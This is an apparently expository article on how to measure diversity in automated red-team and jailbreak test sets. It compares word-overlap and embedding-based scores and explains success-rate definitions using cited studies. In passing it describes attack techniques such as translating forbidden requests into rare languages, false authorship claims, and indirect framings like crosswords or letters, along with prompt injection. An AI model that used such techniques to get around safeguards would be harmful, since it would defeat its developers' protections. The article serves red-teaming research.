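# Diversity metrics for adversarial test sets: what they measure and which to trust

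## Red-team test sets and what their diversity is meant to show

Red teaming means attacking a system to learn how it fails before someone hostile does. For an AI model, this mostly means writing inputs that might get the model to do something its developer has ruled out, such as leaking a password or sending money to a stranger. Automated red teaming uses a program, usually another language model, to write the inputs, and can produce thousands in one run. The inputs that work form an adversarial test set. Researchers who publish such a set often include a diversity score as evidence that it contains many different ways of breaking the model rather than many versions of the same one.

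### Targets, judges and two success rates

The target is the model under test, and the attacker is the person or model that writes the inputs. A judge marks each input as a success or failure based on what the target did. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a few lines of code that check, for example, whether money left an account.

Whether an attack counts as a success therefore depends on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attack methods against three small open models and scored the results with three judges. One method translated forbidden requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time under a judge that checked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time under a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were. On one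 target model, 31 of 50 responses only translated the request back into English. A diversity score computed over "successes" includes any attacks the judge wrongly counted, so a varied set of attacks can score well even if none of them made the model fail.

"Attack success rate" has two meanings, which can give very different figures. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) defines it per attempt, as successes divided by attempts. It can also be measured per scenario (a fixed task plus a fixed goal for the attacker), as the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model gives both. In a coding test with Anthropic's extra attack detectors switched off, the attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and in 31 of the 40 scenarios. In a test where the model operated a computer's graphical interface,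 2 of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) succeeded, but they were in different scenarios, so the scenario-level figure was 2 of 14.

Most of that gap comes from repeated attempts. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 1%, where the chance reaches about 60% after 90 attempts even though no attempt is better than the first. If the 9.26% success rate had been the same in every coding scenario, attackers would almost certainly have succeeded in all 40. They failed in nine, so the successes must have been concentrated in the easier scenarios. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because published rates usually count the attacker's goals rather than the attacks. Neither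 way of counting measures variety, since attackers could have used 31 different tricks or just one in the 31 scenarios where they succeeded.

### Why researchers report diversity

Training that rewards an attacker only for success gives it no extra reward for finding a second trick once the first one works. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on this point, which used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write prompts that made a larger one, GPT-2-xl, produce toxic text. The reward combined a classifier's confidence that the resulting text was toxic with the distance between the embeddings of the prompts in a batch.

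An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained network called an encoder assigns to a text. Training arranges these lists so that texts the encoder treats as alike point in nearly the same direction. For example, "How do I reset my password?" lands close to "I've forgotten my login" and far from a soup recipe. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their magnitudes. It equals 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, so (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are 0.2 apart, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1 apart. The average distance over every pair in a set gives the set a diversity score. This score reflects only the differences that the encoder captures, which may or may not be the ones that matter to a tester.

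With both terms in the reward, the trained attackers' prompts drew toxic text 31% of the time on average, compared with under 1% when GPT-2-xl wrote unprompted. When Casper and colleagues repeated the training without the diversity term, the attacker's prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you". This kind of repetition, called mode collapse, also occurred in a second experiment, which aimed to get false statements out of a version of GPT-3. There, the attacker trained without the term wrote the identical prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

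In the ablation's toxicity run, though, the collapsed prompts drew no toxic text at all. The search had got stuck on prompts that didn't work, so the ablation does not quite show an attacker repeating one successful attack. Some collapse also remained even with the diversity term.

Better examples of one successful strategy crowding out others come from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads while doing a task. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) collects several. Two of the seven strategies in one attacker's library supplied about 80% of the examples it reused. GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) uses embedding distances to track how such narrowing can deepen during training. In the most telling case, from a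 red-teaming system called ASPIRE, a search that only refined what already worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while a search that only looked for new things had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. Ranking the two by success rate would favor the search that found less than a third as many vulnerabilities.

### Five things that can vary

A set of successful inputs can vary in wording, topic, the harm the attacker is after, and technique. Technique is the way an input is built to cause a failure, whatever its topic and aim. The target's responses can also vary, as can the underlying defects, meaning what would have to change in the target for the failures to stop. A set can easily vary in one of these ways without varying in the others.

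Suppose a library runs a chat assistant for readers of detective novels and instructs it never to reveal the culprit. One tester collects 100 messages, each about a different novel, that get it to name the culprit anyway. The tester words each message differently but always claims to be the novel's author, checking the last chapter for misprints. Wording and topic vary about as much as they could, but all 100 messages use the same technique. A second tester sticks to one novel and asks for a crossword with the culprit as an answer, a letter from the culprit's mother, a translation of the final page, and so on. This set uses many techniques on a single topic, and the assistant reveals the same name every time.

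Defects need not correspond to any of this. The library's developers might investigate the second set and find that the assistant applies its rule only to messages containing the word "ending" or "spoiler". The crossword, the letter and the translation would then all exploit the same defect, and one repair would stop all three. A single technique can also exploit two defects. The authorship claim might work in English because the assistant accepts whatever users tell it about themselves, and in Welsh because it never learned the rule in Welsh.

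Diversity of wording and topic is the easiest to measure because a program can compute it from the text. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures both. It discards any prompt that shares too many two-word sequences with an earlier success, then clusters the embeddings of the remaining prompts and counts the clusters as topics. The clustering is needed because prompts with different wording can still all concern the same subject. Measuring diversity of technique requires a labelling scheme. Damianakis and Psounis sort injections by how they were built and deliberately leave out the goal and the channel of delivery. *ASPIRE* (2026) keeps separate tallies for the consequence of an attack, the injection method and the place in the environment where the injected text sat. The diversity of responses can also differ from that of prompts. Casper and colleagues noticed that the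 toxic completions covered more topics than the prompts that elicited them.

The defect is the hardest of the five to measure because it is not in the text. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) comes closest with one of its definitions, which treats a failure as already seen if existing fixes would resolve it.

### What a diverse set is for

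People build red-team test sets to find failures, to train a defence, or to support a claim that a system is safe. One set rarely suits all three purposes. Hu and colleagues, who divide the purposes similarly, suggest prioritising coverage of risk categories when looking for risks, diversity when fine-tuning a model for safety, and resemblance to real users' messages when estimating how often a live product will misbehave.

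One successful attack per defect is enough when the goal is to find failures. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this kind of red teaming as a sort of "existence proof". Further copies of a known failure waste a reader's time but do no other harm. Balance between categories hardly matters. An unusual successful attack that appears only once may be the most useful item in the set.

Training a defence requires more from the data, because the proportions of different attacks matter. Narrow training data can apparently make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. Damianakis and Psounis describe a study that added machine-generated attacks, clustered on two templates, to a model's defensive training. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also report that when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in the output of its tools, early versions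 became more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pastes in.

*StepSafe* (2026) fills gaps in existing data by adding 512 red-teamed records of agents doing something unsafe, each paired with a harmless counterpart. It concentrates them on violations that were rare in that data. As a share of the unsafe training data, reporting faults grew 7.9-fold and state-tracking faults 3.6-fold. A single example of a rare technique would probably have done very little to improve the defence.

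A safety claim is the most demanding use of a test set, since it concerns failures that nobody has found. Damianakis and Psounis formalize the difficulty. Let R_c be the rate at which the target survives a best-effort attacker restricted to class c of techniques. A tester who tries only the classes in a subset S measures the minimum of R_c over S, which is never lower than the minimum over all classes, so omitting a class can make the target look safer but never less safe.

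Their example is Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With 150 tries at each scenario, an adaptive attacker failed to break the model in 60% of scenarios. When restricted to one particular technique, it failed in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker had evidently not fully explored that technique. For the same reason, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that generated tests give little assurance without an adequacy argument, a case for thinking that the tests reach the failures that matter. It cites earlier studies of neural networks in which tests that activated more neurons did not necessarily detect more faults.

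Some safety claims are about ordinary use rather than determined attack. Supporting them requires inputs drawn from ordinary use, or a correction for how the test inputs differ from it, and a test set chosen for its variety is a poor substitute.

### Three meanings of "coverage"

Researchers use the word "coverage" for at least three quantities, and a high value of one is compatible with a low value of another.

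Taxonomy coverage is the share of categories on a fixed list that have at least one success. It depends on the list and how finely it is divided. Damianakis and Psounis use a taxonomy of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, so one attack log gets three coverage figures, one per level. Coverage also depends on the threshold for counting a category as covered. Hu and colleagues use 14 policies in eight languages, which makes 112 cells, and count a cell only if more than 1,000 of 10,000 generated prompts are unique successes. *StepSafe* instead uses "taxonomy coverage" to mean how the data are distributed among the categories.

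Sample coverage is the probability that the next item from the same source will belong to a category already seen. Its complement is the probability that the item will belong to a new category. Li and colleagues bound a similar quantity, the probability that the next output will contain a failure of a kind not yet seen, to determine when a developer has tested enough to release a system. Sample coverage is specific to the source, so it differs between attackers and between populations of users.

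Failure coverage is the share of the target's real, distinct failures that the test set contains. Readers tend to take "coverage" to mean this, but it is usually unknown because nobody has a full list of the target's failures.

Sample coverage, taxonomy coverage and failure coverage can differ widely. Suppose an attacker can use only five techniques and runs until all five have succeeded. Its sample coverage by technique is 100%, since the next success must use one of the five. If the taxonomy lists those same five, taxonomy coverage is also 100%. But if the target has 50 defects and each technique exposes a different one, failure coverage is 10%.

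Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a somewhat similar case in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their automated method found 47 validated vulnerabilities in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, covering all six of their threat categories, while human experts on the same budget found 12. Six vulnerabilities are enough to cover six categories, so at least 41 of the 47 added nothing to the coverage figure.

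### Two sets of a hundred

Take two invented test sets, each containing 100 successes against the same target, and sort the successes by technique.

| | Technique 1 | Technique 2 | Technique 3 | Technique 4 | Technique 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 96 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Someone hunting for failures has a reason to prefer set A, which contains one more technique than set B. Someone training a defence would probably prefer set B, because set A has only one example each of four of its five techniques. Both preferences are sensible, and any formula that ranks the two sets by diversity favours one preference over the other. A developer who wants to call the target safe should also worry that four of set A's techniques appeared only once in 100 successes, since it would be a little surprising if the next 100 included no new ones.

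## Scores based on shared words

The diversity scores that take the least compute count how often the texts in a set repeat one another's words. They require no encoder, judge or list of categories. Red-teaming papers have reported one of these scores, self-BLEU, since at least 2022, and some still use it as their main measure of diversity.

### N-grams, BLEU and self-BLEU

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. "Where is the cat" contains four 1-grams (its single words), three 2-grams ("where is", "is the" and "the cat"), two 3-grams and one 4-gram.

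BLEU dates from 2002 and scores a machine translation by its overlap with translations written by people, known as references. The first step is to find, for each n, the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in a reference:

pₙ = (n-grams of the translation that occur in a reference) ÷ (all n-grams of the translation)

Repeats count only as often as they occur in a single reference, so "the the the" gets one match out of three against "the cat sat". BLEU usually takes the geometric mean of p₁ to p₄ and multiplies it by a penalty, B, which is below 1 when the translation is shorter than the references:

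BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

A single zero among the four makes the whole score zero, unless the program applies a small correction called smoothing.

Self-BLEU computes a BLEU score for each text in a set, using the remaining texts as references, and averages the scores. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) writes this, for a set V, as the mean of BLEU(t, V∖{t}) over every text t in V. A high value means a lot of repetition, so many papers report 1 − self-BLEU, which rises with diversity. Larger sets tend to look more repetitive because every added text is another chance of a match. The 2023 paper therefore compares random subsets of equal size and averages over 100 of them.

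Papers use the name Self-BLEU for several different calculations. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, took each prompt's highest BLEU score against 1,000 sampled prompts. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, describe a version that compares texts in pairs. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) adds up the scores for several n-gram lengths. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, use single words only.

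### Distinct-n and compression ratio

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set divided by the total number of n-grams, so a set that never repeats an n-gram scores 1.

Compression ratio uses an ordinary file compressor. Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, join all the texts into one file, compress it with gzip, and calculate

compression ratio = original size ÷ compressed size

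Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive files shrink more and a higher compression ratio means less diversity. It searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, roughly 5,000 English words, so it can miss identical prompts that are far apart.

### Four paraphrases and four requests

The first of these two sets makes one request in four ways:

- How do I bake bread at home?
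- Please explain making bread in my kitchen.
- Give me instructions for a homemade loaf.
- What's a good method for homemade bread?

The second makes four requests in the same sentence frame:

- How do I bake bread at home?
- How do I sharpen knives at home?
- How do I train puppies at home?
- How do I brew beer at home?

Every message has seven words, so the length penalty doesn't affect the score. In the second set, each message shares five of its seven words with the others ("how", "do", "I", "at" and "home"). Self-BLEU on single words is therefore 0.71, and the diversity score is 0.29.

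In the first set, the first two messages each share only "bread" with the others (1/7 each). The third shares "for", "a" and "homemade" (3/7), and the fourth shares those three and "bread" (4/7). The average is 9/28, or 0.32, so the diversity score is 0.68. The paraphrases score more than twice as high as the four separate requests.

| Score (higher means more diverse) | Paraphrases | Same frame |
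|---|---|---|
| 1 − self-BLEU, single words, all other messages as references | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| 1 − self-BLEU, single words, closest other message only | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1 − self-BLEU, single words, average over pairs | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 1 − self-BLEU, up to four words, no smoothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Every score that differs between the two sets rates the paraphrases as more diverse, and longer n-grams don't correct this. The paraphrases have no two-word sequence in common, so they get the maximum distinct-2 score. Standard BLEU is the same for both sets because neither repeats any four-word sequence. In the first three rows, the same four paraphrases score from 0.68 to 0.86 on "1 − self-BLEU", depending on how it is defined.

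The low score for the second set is defensible because the frame might be the attack technique, but the high score for the first set is harder to defend.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) gives a similar pair of sets, each with four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. In the first, the couple sometimes leaves the dog behind and the dog sometimes enjoys the outing. The second mostly rearranges a single statement about a daily walk, yet it scores higher for diversity on 1 − self-BLEU with runs of up to three words (0.59 against 0.49).

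### How self-BLEU spread through red teaming

In the 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues, language models wrote questions intended to make a chatbot reply offensively. Questions sampled from an untrained attacker drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Questions from the most aggressively trained attacker did so over 40% of the time, but their self-BLEU was 84.4 on a scale of 100, compared with 42.3 for the untrained attacker. The share of three-word sequences that were unique fell from 70.5% to 23.3%. The cause was that 78% of the trained attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", mostly asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The high self-BLEU correctly reflected this repetition, and three other measures of word variety ranked the six generation methods in the same order.

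*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) assesses diversity the way Perez and colleagues did. Dang and colleagues also report 1 − self-BLEU, calculated on single words, for RainbowPlus, a program that fills a grid of risk categories and attack styles with successful prompts. Both RainbowPlus and its predecessor, Rainbow, score about 0.84. Because self-BLEU is slow to compute, Dang and colleagues calculated it for a version of RainbowPlus that keeps only one prompt per cell. The full version found up to 10,418 prompts against one target, compared with Rainbow's 100, so the score covers hardly any of the full version's prompts. RainbowPlus also discards candidate prompts that overlap too much by BLEU, so the score partly reflects that filter.

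PersonaTeaming builds on RainbowPlus by having a language model rewrite prompts in the voice of a persona, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. The first version, *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), uses the single-word score from Dang and colleagues. The expanded *PersonaTeaming* paper of May 2026 keeps that score as the main diversity measure, for the stated purpose of consistency with earlier work.

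Using a familiar score makes comparisons within a paper easy, because the same measure applies to the baseline and the new method. In the 2026 experiments, unmodified RainbowPlus averaged 0.592 across six target models, and adding automatically generated personas of everyday users raised the average to 0.670.

Scores from different papers have not been comparable, even when the formula is nominally the same. RainbowPlus scores about 0.84 in its own paper and about 0.6 in both versions of PersonaTeaming. This gap is three times as large as the improvement from adding personas. The experiments used different models to write the prompts and different starting prompts, and Dang and colleagues scored only one prompt per cell. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

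Using the same formula as earlier work also preserves its weaknesses. A rise from 0.592 to 0.670 means that, in a prompt of 20 words, one or two fewer words match those in another prompt. *PersonaTeaming* suggests that details such as a persona's job and family situation supply a vocabulary and a setting without making an attack more likely to work. The added vocabulary could be enough to produce the rise. The paper also defines the score over the rewritten prompts, whether or not they succeeded. Only 16% of attempts in this condition did, so most of the diversity is probably among failed attacks.

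### Tests of the scores

Tevet and Berant separate diversity of form (how people say something) from diversity of content (what they say). Their first test varied a language model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Distinct-n, averaged over runs of one to five words, followed temperature more closely than human ratings of diversity did, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 on three writing tasks, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for the human ratings. This is probably because temperature mostly changes form.

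For the second test, crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as possible, then picked one response and rephrased it five times. Each task had 100 sets of each kind. The table gives the share of sets that each measure sorted correctly at its best cut-off. Guessing would get 50%.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Sentence completions |
|---|---|---|---|
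| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Sentence embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

The test is deliberately hard on word-based scores, since the workers were told to vary their wording in both kinds of set. But an attacker model that rewords one successful prompt produces the same kind of data. Distinct-n did better than chance, which suggests that people who change what they say usually change some of the words too.

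Shaib and colleagues examined how the scores relate to each other and to text length, using six language models' summaries of news articles. Compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with most other word-based scores, so it can stand in for them and takes much less computation. Self-BLEU was the exception, and they recommend reporting it as well because it adds separate information, though I'd be cautious about that.

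Every source in the comparison, including human writers, had a self-BLEU between 0 and 0.05. Because the score varied so little, it was unlikely to correlate strongly with anything.

Length also distorts the comparison, because longer texts contain more repetition. StableLM wrote the longest summaries of one collection of articles and looked the most repetitive, with a compression ratio of 2.72 against 2.54 for Llama 2. When Shaib and colleagues cut every summary to the length of the shortest one for the same article, the order reversed, with Llama 2 at 2.96 and StableLM at 2.39. They advise reporting text length alongside any of these scores.

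Some scores take too long to compute on large sets. Shaib and colleagues estimated that self-BLEU and similar scores would take between 48 and 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions. These scores compare every text with every other, which makes about 1.25 billion pairs, whereas gzip reads the file once.

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 scores on sets of four sentences that each had to use the same few given words. Some sets were sensible and varied, and some contained paraphrases. Others were deliberately bad: nonsense, sentences with their nouns swapped, or sentences with all their words shuffled. GPT-4o rated each set's diversity, and a score's accuracy was the share of pairs of sets in which it was higher for the set GPT-4o rated more diverse. On a sample of 70 pairs, GPT-4o's choices matched those of human annotators 80.6% of the time.

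On good sentences, self-BLEU with runs of up to three words was right in 67% to 74% of pairs, depending on which model wrote the sentences. On bad sentences it was right in only 28% to 40% of pairs, which is worse than chance. Vendi scores, which use the similarities between items to estimate how many are effectively different, were right in about 70% to 88% of pairs on the bad sentences when calculated from embeddings.

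Shuffling words explains part of the failure. It adds no content but breaks up the word sequences that sentences share, and for one model it raised the average diversity score from 80 to 97 out of 100. Shuffling doesn't affect the single-word version in RainbowPlus and PersonaTeaming, which ignores word order.

Not every word-based score failed. Distinct-4 was right in 66% to 79% of the low-quality pairs, and a measure of how evenly two-word sequences occur was right in 66% to 88%. The distinct-4 result is puzzling because its average scores rank the three kinds of bad set in the same order as self-BLEU's do. On a second dataset, where the task was to explain why a statement makes no sense, self-BLEU and the embedding-based Vendi scores were each roughly 77% accurate.

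### From ordinary text to adversarial prompts

None of these three studies used adversarial prompts. The scores should still fail to detect paraphrases in such prompts, because the formulas treat "loaf" and "bread" as no more alike than "loaf" and "puppies". The effect of length may well be worse in red teaming, where one set can contain both one-line questions and page-long role-play scenarios.

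The results on low-quality text carry over less well to adversarial test sets. GPT-4o was told not to treat nonsense as genuine diversity, which is reasonable for sentences about dogs and parks. But garbled text can itself be an attack technique, and a tester would want a score to reflect it.

Paraphrases can also matter more in red teaming. Because the library assistant has a keyword-triggered rule, for example, rewording a request could expose a defect that the original wording missed. That rewording will raise a word-based score, but useless rewordings will raise it just as much.

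### Finding copies and templates

A low diversity score is more informative than a high one. A set in which most prompts share most of their words almost certainly contains copies or prompts made from a template, but two prompts can share few words and still be the same attack.

Taking each prompt's highest BLEU against any other prompt, as Perez and colleagues did, finds near-copies that an average over the whole set could hide. Shaib and colleagues also describe a self-repetition score for longer phrases. For each text, it counts how many other texts contain each of the text's four-word sequences, adds up these counts, and takes log(total + 1).

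To detect a template whose words change, Shaib and colleagues replace each word with its part of speech before compressing the text, so "bake bread" and "sharpen knives" both become a verb followed by a noun. The four requests in the bread example would then look almost identical.

Simply compressing a collection can quickly show that it is repetitive. Unnatural Instructions, a set of training instructions that a language model wrote with almost no human labour, had a compression ratio of 4.19, while four other sets of training instructions ranged from 2.58 to 3.12. The gap widened after controlling for length.

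The 2026 *PersonaTeaming* experiments include a case where such a check was useful. When the personas were used without RainbowPlus's grid against one target, Qwen2.5-72B, the rewritten prompts barely differed from the originals. The run looked like a clear improvement by attack success rate per attempt, which was 21% against the baseline's 10%, but its diversity score was 0.10 against the baseline's 0.62.

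## Scores based on distances between embeddings

A decent encoder puts "loaf" close to "bread", so a score based on embeddings shouldn't rate the four paraphrases as more diverse than the four separate requests, as the word-based scores did. The usual choice is an average of cosine similarities. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) calls this the most common diversity metric in the literature. But averaging discards most of the information in the embeddings about how the texts are arranged.

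### Distances within a set, from past attacks and from a seed

Scale every embedding to length 1 and call the results u₁ to uₙ. The cosine distance between two texts is then 1 − uᵢ·uⱼ. The mean pairwise cosine distance is its average over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

D = 2 ÷ (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − uᵢ·uⱼ), summing over pairs with i < j

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates D over successful prompts only. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) does the same but reports similarity, so lower values mean more diversity. *PLAGUE* (2025), which covers multi-turn attacks, averages only over pairs of attacks with the same harmful goal. It embeds the whole dialogue, including the target's replies, so the score reflects variety in those replies as well as in the attacks.

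Published formulas for D are worth checking before reuse. Zhao and colleagues print one that divides the summed similarities by n instead of by the number of pairs. For 1,000 prompts with an average similarity of 0.6, it would give about −600. Their reported values all lie between 0 and 1, so they evidently computed a proper average. The formula in *PLAGUE* divides by the squared lengths of the embeddings, which is harmless only if the encoder returns vectors of length 1.

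Nearest-neighbour distance is the average distance from each text to the closest other text in the set, rather than the average over all pairs. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) call this Chamfer distance in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. Red-teaming papers mostly use the idea during training, to reward an attacker for novelty. *DiveR-CT* bases this reward on the 16 past attacks closest to the new one. Beutel and colleagues use only the closest of the attacker's earlier attempts at the same goal.

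Other rewards average over a whole reference collection. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* uses all past attacks, and *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the pool of past successes. *TriPlay-RL* reports a diversity score that weights cosine similarity and self-BLEU equally, so it's hard to tell whether a change in the score comes from wording or meaning.

The last kind of distance is between each attack and its seed, the prompt that the attacker started from. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) reports this alongside D. Attacks from the CodeChameleon method were on average 0.75 from their seeds but only 0.29 from each other, as if the method had moved every seed to roughly the same place. A large distance from the seed shows that the attacker changed the text a lot, but the attacker may have made the same change every time. Beutel and colleagues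 reward closeness to the seed, because their seeds are already varied and staying near them keeps the attacks different from each other.

The 2025 version of *PersonaTeaming* has a more elaborate seed measure, meant to capture how varied the changes to the seeds are. It subtracts the seed's embedding from each successful prompt's embedding, then averages the straight-line distances between these difference vectors. If every seed got the same persona preamble, the difference vectors should be similar and the score low.

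But if the attacker turns every seed into the same prompt, that prompt's embedding cancels out when the difference vectors are compared, and the score becomes the average distance between the seeds. For seeds at right angles to each other, this is √2, or 1.41. If all the seeds and prompts were at right angles, the score would be 2. The reported values of 1.65 to 1.85 are less impressive given that total collapse can score 1.41. A companion measure avoids this problem by subtracting the nearest failed prompt instead of the seed. Identical successes have the same nearest failure, so they score 0.

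### Why the average depends only on the centre

Let m be the average of the n unit vectors, which is the centre of the cloud of embeddings. The squared length of their sum is n²|m|². Multiplying the sum out gives one term for each vector with itself, each equal to 1, and one for every ordered pair of different vectors:

n²|m|² = n + Σ uᵢ·uⱼ, summing over i ≠ j

There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the average similarity between different texts is (n|m|² − 1) ÷ (n − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives

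D = n/(n − 1) × (1 − |m|²)

The average pairwise cosine distance between the unit vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) can be calculated directly or from their centre. The pairwise distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 1, which average 0.53. The centre is (0.6, 0.533), with a squared length of 0.644, and 3/2 × (1 − 0.644) is also 0.53.

The score is quick to compute because a program can add up the vectors once instead of comparing every pair. But any two sets of the same size whose centres are equally far from the origin get the same score, however differently their texts are arranged.

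Each set in the table contains 100 texts. Sets A and B are the invented test sets from earlier. Set A has 96 successful attacks using one technique and one using each of four others, while set B has 25 using each of four techniques. To keep the arithmetic simple, attacks using the same technique have identical embeddings here, and attacks using different techniques have embeddings at right angles to each other.

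| Set of 100 texts | Mean pairwise distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| One text, 100 times | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two opposite texts, 50 times each | 1.01 | 0.00 |
| Ten texts at right angles, 10 times each | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Set A | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Set B | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| 100 texts at right angles | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A set containing two texts with opposite embeddings, each repeated 50 times, gets the highest possible score for its size because its centre is exactly at the origin. It scores higher than 100 texts that have nothing in common. Real encoders seldom place two texts in opposite directions, so this case matters little in practice.

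The ten repeated texts are a more realistic worry. With k unrelated texts repeated equally often, |m|² is 1/k, so D rises quickly and then flattens as k grows. Two texts score 0.51, five score 0.81, ten score 0.91 and twenty score 0.96. The D scores of an attacker that found 20 tricks and one that found 100 would differ by only 0.04, while their effective numbers would be 20 and 100.

D also scores set A at about a tenth of set B, because set A's four rare techniques hardly move the centre.

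A test in *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark for generating research ideas, compared sets of papers by the cosine similarity of their centres, and its results show that a centre can reveal little about real texts. Replacing every paper in a set with others on the same topic lowered the similarity only from 1.00 to 0.88. When two search methods found almost entirely different papers for the same subfield, the centres of the two sets still had a similarity of 0.87. Comparing the centres of two sets differs from calculating D for one set, but it fails for a similar reason.

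### How the average did in a benchmark

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items. They built sequences of five sets in which only one property changed: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how unrelated the categories were. Some sets contained simulated points, and others contained Wikipedia sentences grouped by article topic. They checked whether each measure put the five sets in the right order.

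Mean pairwise distance did fairly well on the simulated points, but on the Wikipedia sentences its average rank correlation with the true order was about half as high, and several measures did better on all three properties. The paper's first recommendation is not to use mean pairwise distance. For detecting the number of categories, the paper suggests nearest-neighbour distance or the total length of the shortest network that links all the points.

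The formula for D probably explains part of this. Going from 10 to 50 unrelated, equally common categories raises D only from 0.90 to 0.98, and the rise would be even smaller for this benchmark because its categories belonged to ten fixed groups of related topics. Noise can easily hide such a small difference, and about 18% of the sentences that Su and colleagues checked were not really about their assigned topic.

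I wouldn't treat the benchmark as conclusive for adversarial prompts. The results for D varied with the encoder, and the benchmark used single sentences from an encyclopedia, whereas an attack can be a page long.

### Nearest neighbours and repeated attacks

Nearest-neighbour distance is 0 whenever every text has an exact copy, however many different texts the set contains. In the table, ten texts repeated ten times therefore get the same score as one text repeated 100 times, and fifty different attacks that each appear twice would also score 0. The score also tends to fall as a set grows, because an added text may be closer to an existing text than that text's previous nearest neighbour was. Comparisons therefore need sets of equal size, preferably after removing duplicates.

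*Measuring Diversity* (2024) discusses an alternative called #Circles, which is the size of the largest group of texts that are all more than some threshold apart. With a threshold of 0.5, it would give 10 for the ten repeated texts, 5 for set A, 4 for set B and 100 for the 100 unrelated texts. These scores are sensible, but they depend on the threshold. If it's too high, every set scores 1, and if it's too low, the score is the number of distinct texts. Computing the exact score is also impractical for large sets.

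Measuring distance to the nearest neighbours instead of to all past attacks matters more when the distance is used as a reward. The average distance from a new attack x to all past attacks is 1 − x·m, where m is now their centre. An attacker can therefore earn a high reward with an attack whose embedding points away from m, and can keep earning it by repeating that attack. Zhao and colleagues proved that after t attacks, repeating the latest one changes the reward by at most about 2/(t + 1).

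Suppose the history contains 1,000 attacks and the attacker finds one whose embedding is at right angles to all of theirs. Its average distance from the history is 1. The first repeat of that attack scores 0.999, and the hundredth still scores about 0.91. If the reward uses only the 16 nearest past attacks, the first repeat scores 0.94 and the sixteenth scores 0.

Something like this seems to have happened in practice. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the prompts from curiosity-driven training had mostly spread in a single direction. They also trained a version of their own attacker that was rewarded for average distance from all earlier attacks instead of from the 16 nearest. Its mean pairwise distance was slightly higher (0.411 against 0.391), but its self-BLEU diversity was lower (0.792 against 0.834), as were both Vendi scores. These differences are small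 compared with the variation between the three training runs, so I put more weight on the algebra.

Averaging over a fixed set of reference attacks has a similar weakness, because the centre of the set never moves. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* rewards distance from such a set. The reward made successful attacks more varied and helped on unfamiliar tasks, but slightly reduced success on familiar ones. With some settings, adding it made training collapse, and the paper has no explanation for this.

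### What encoders respond to

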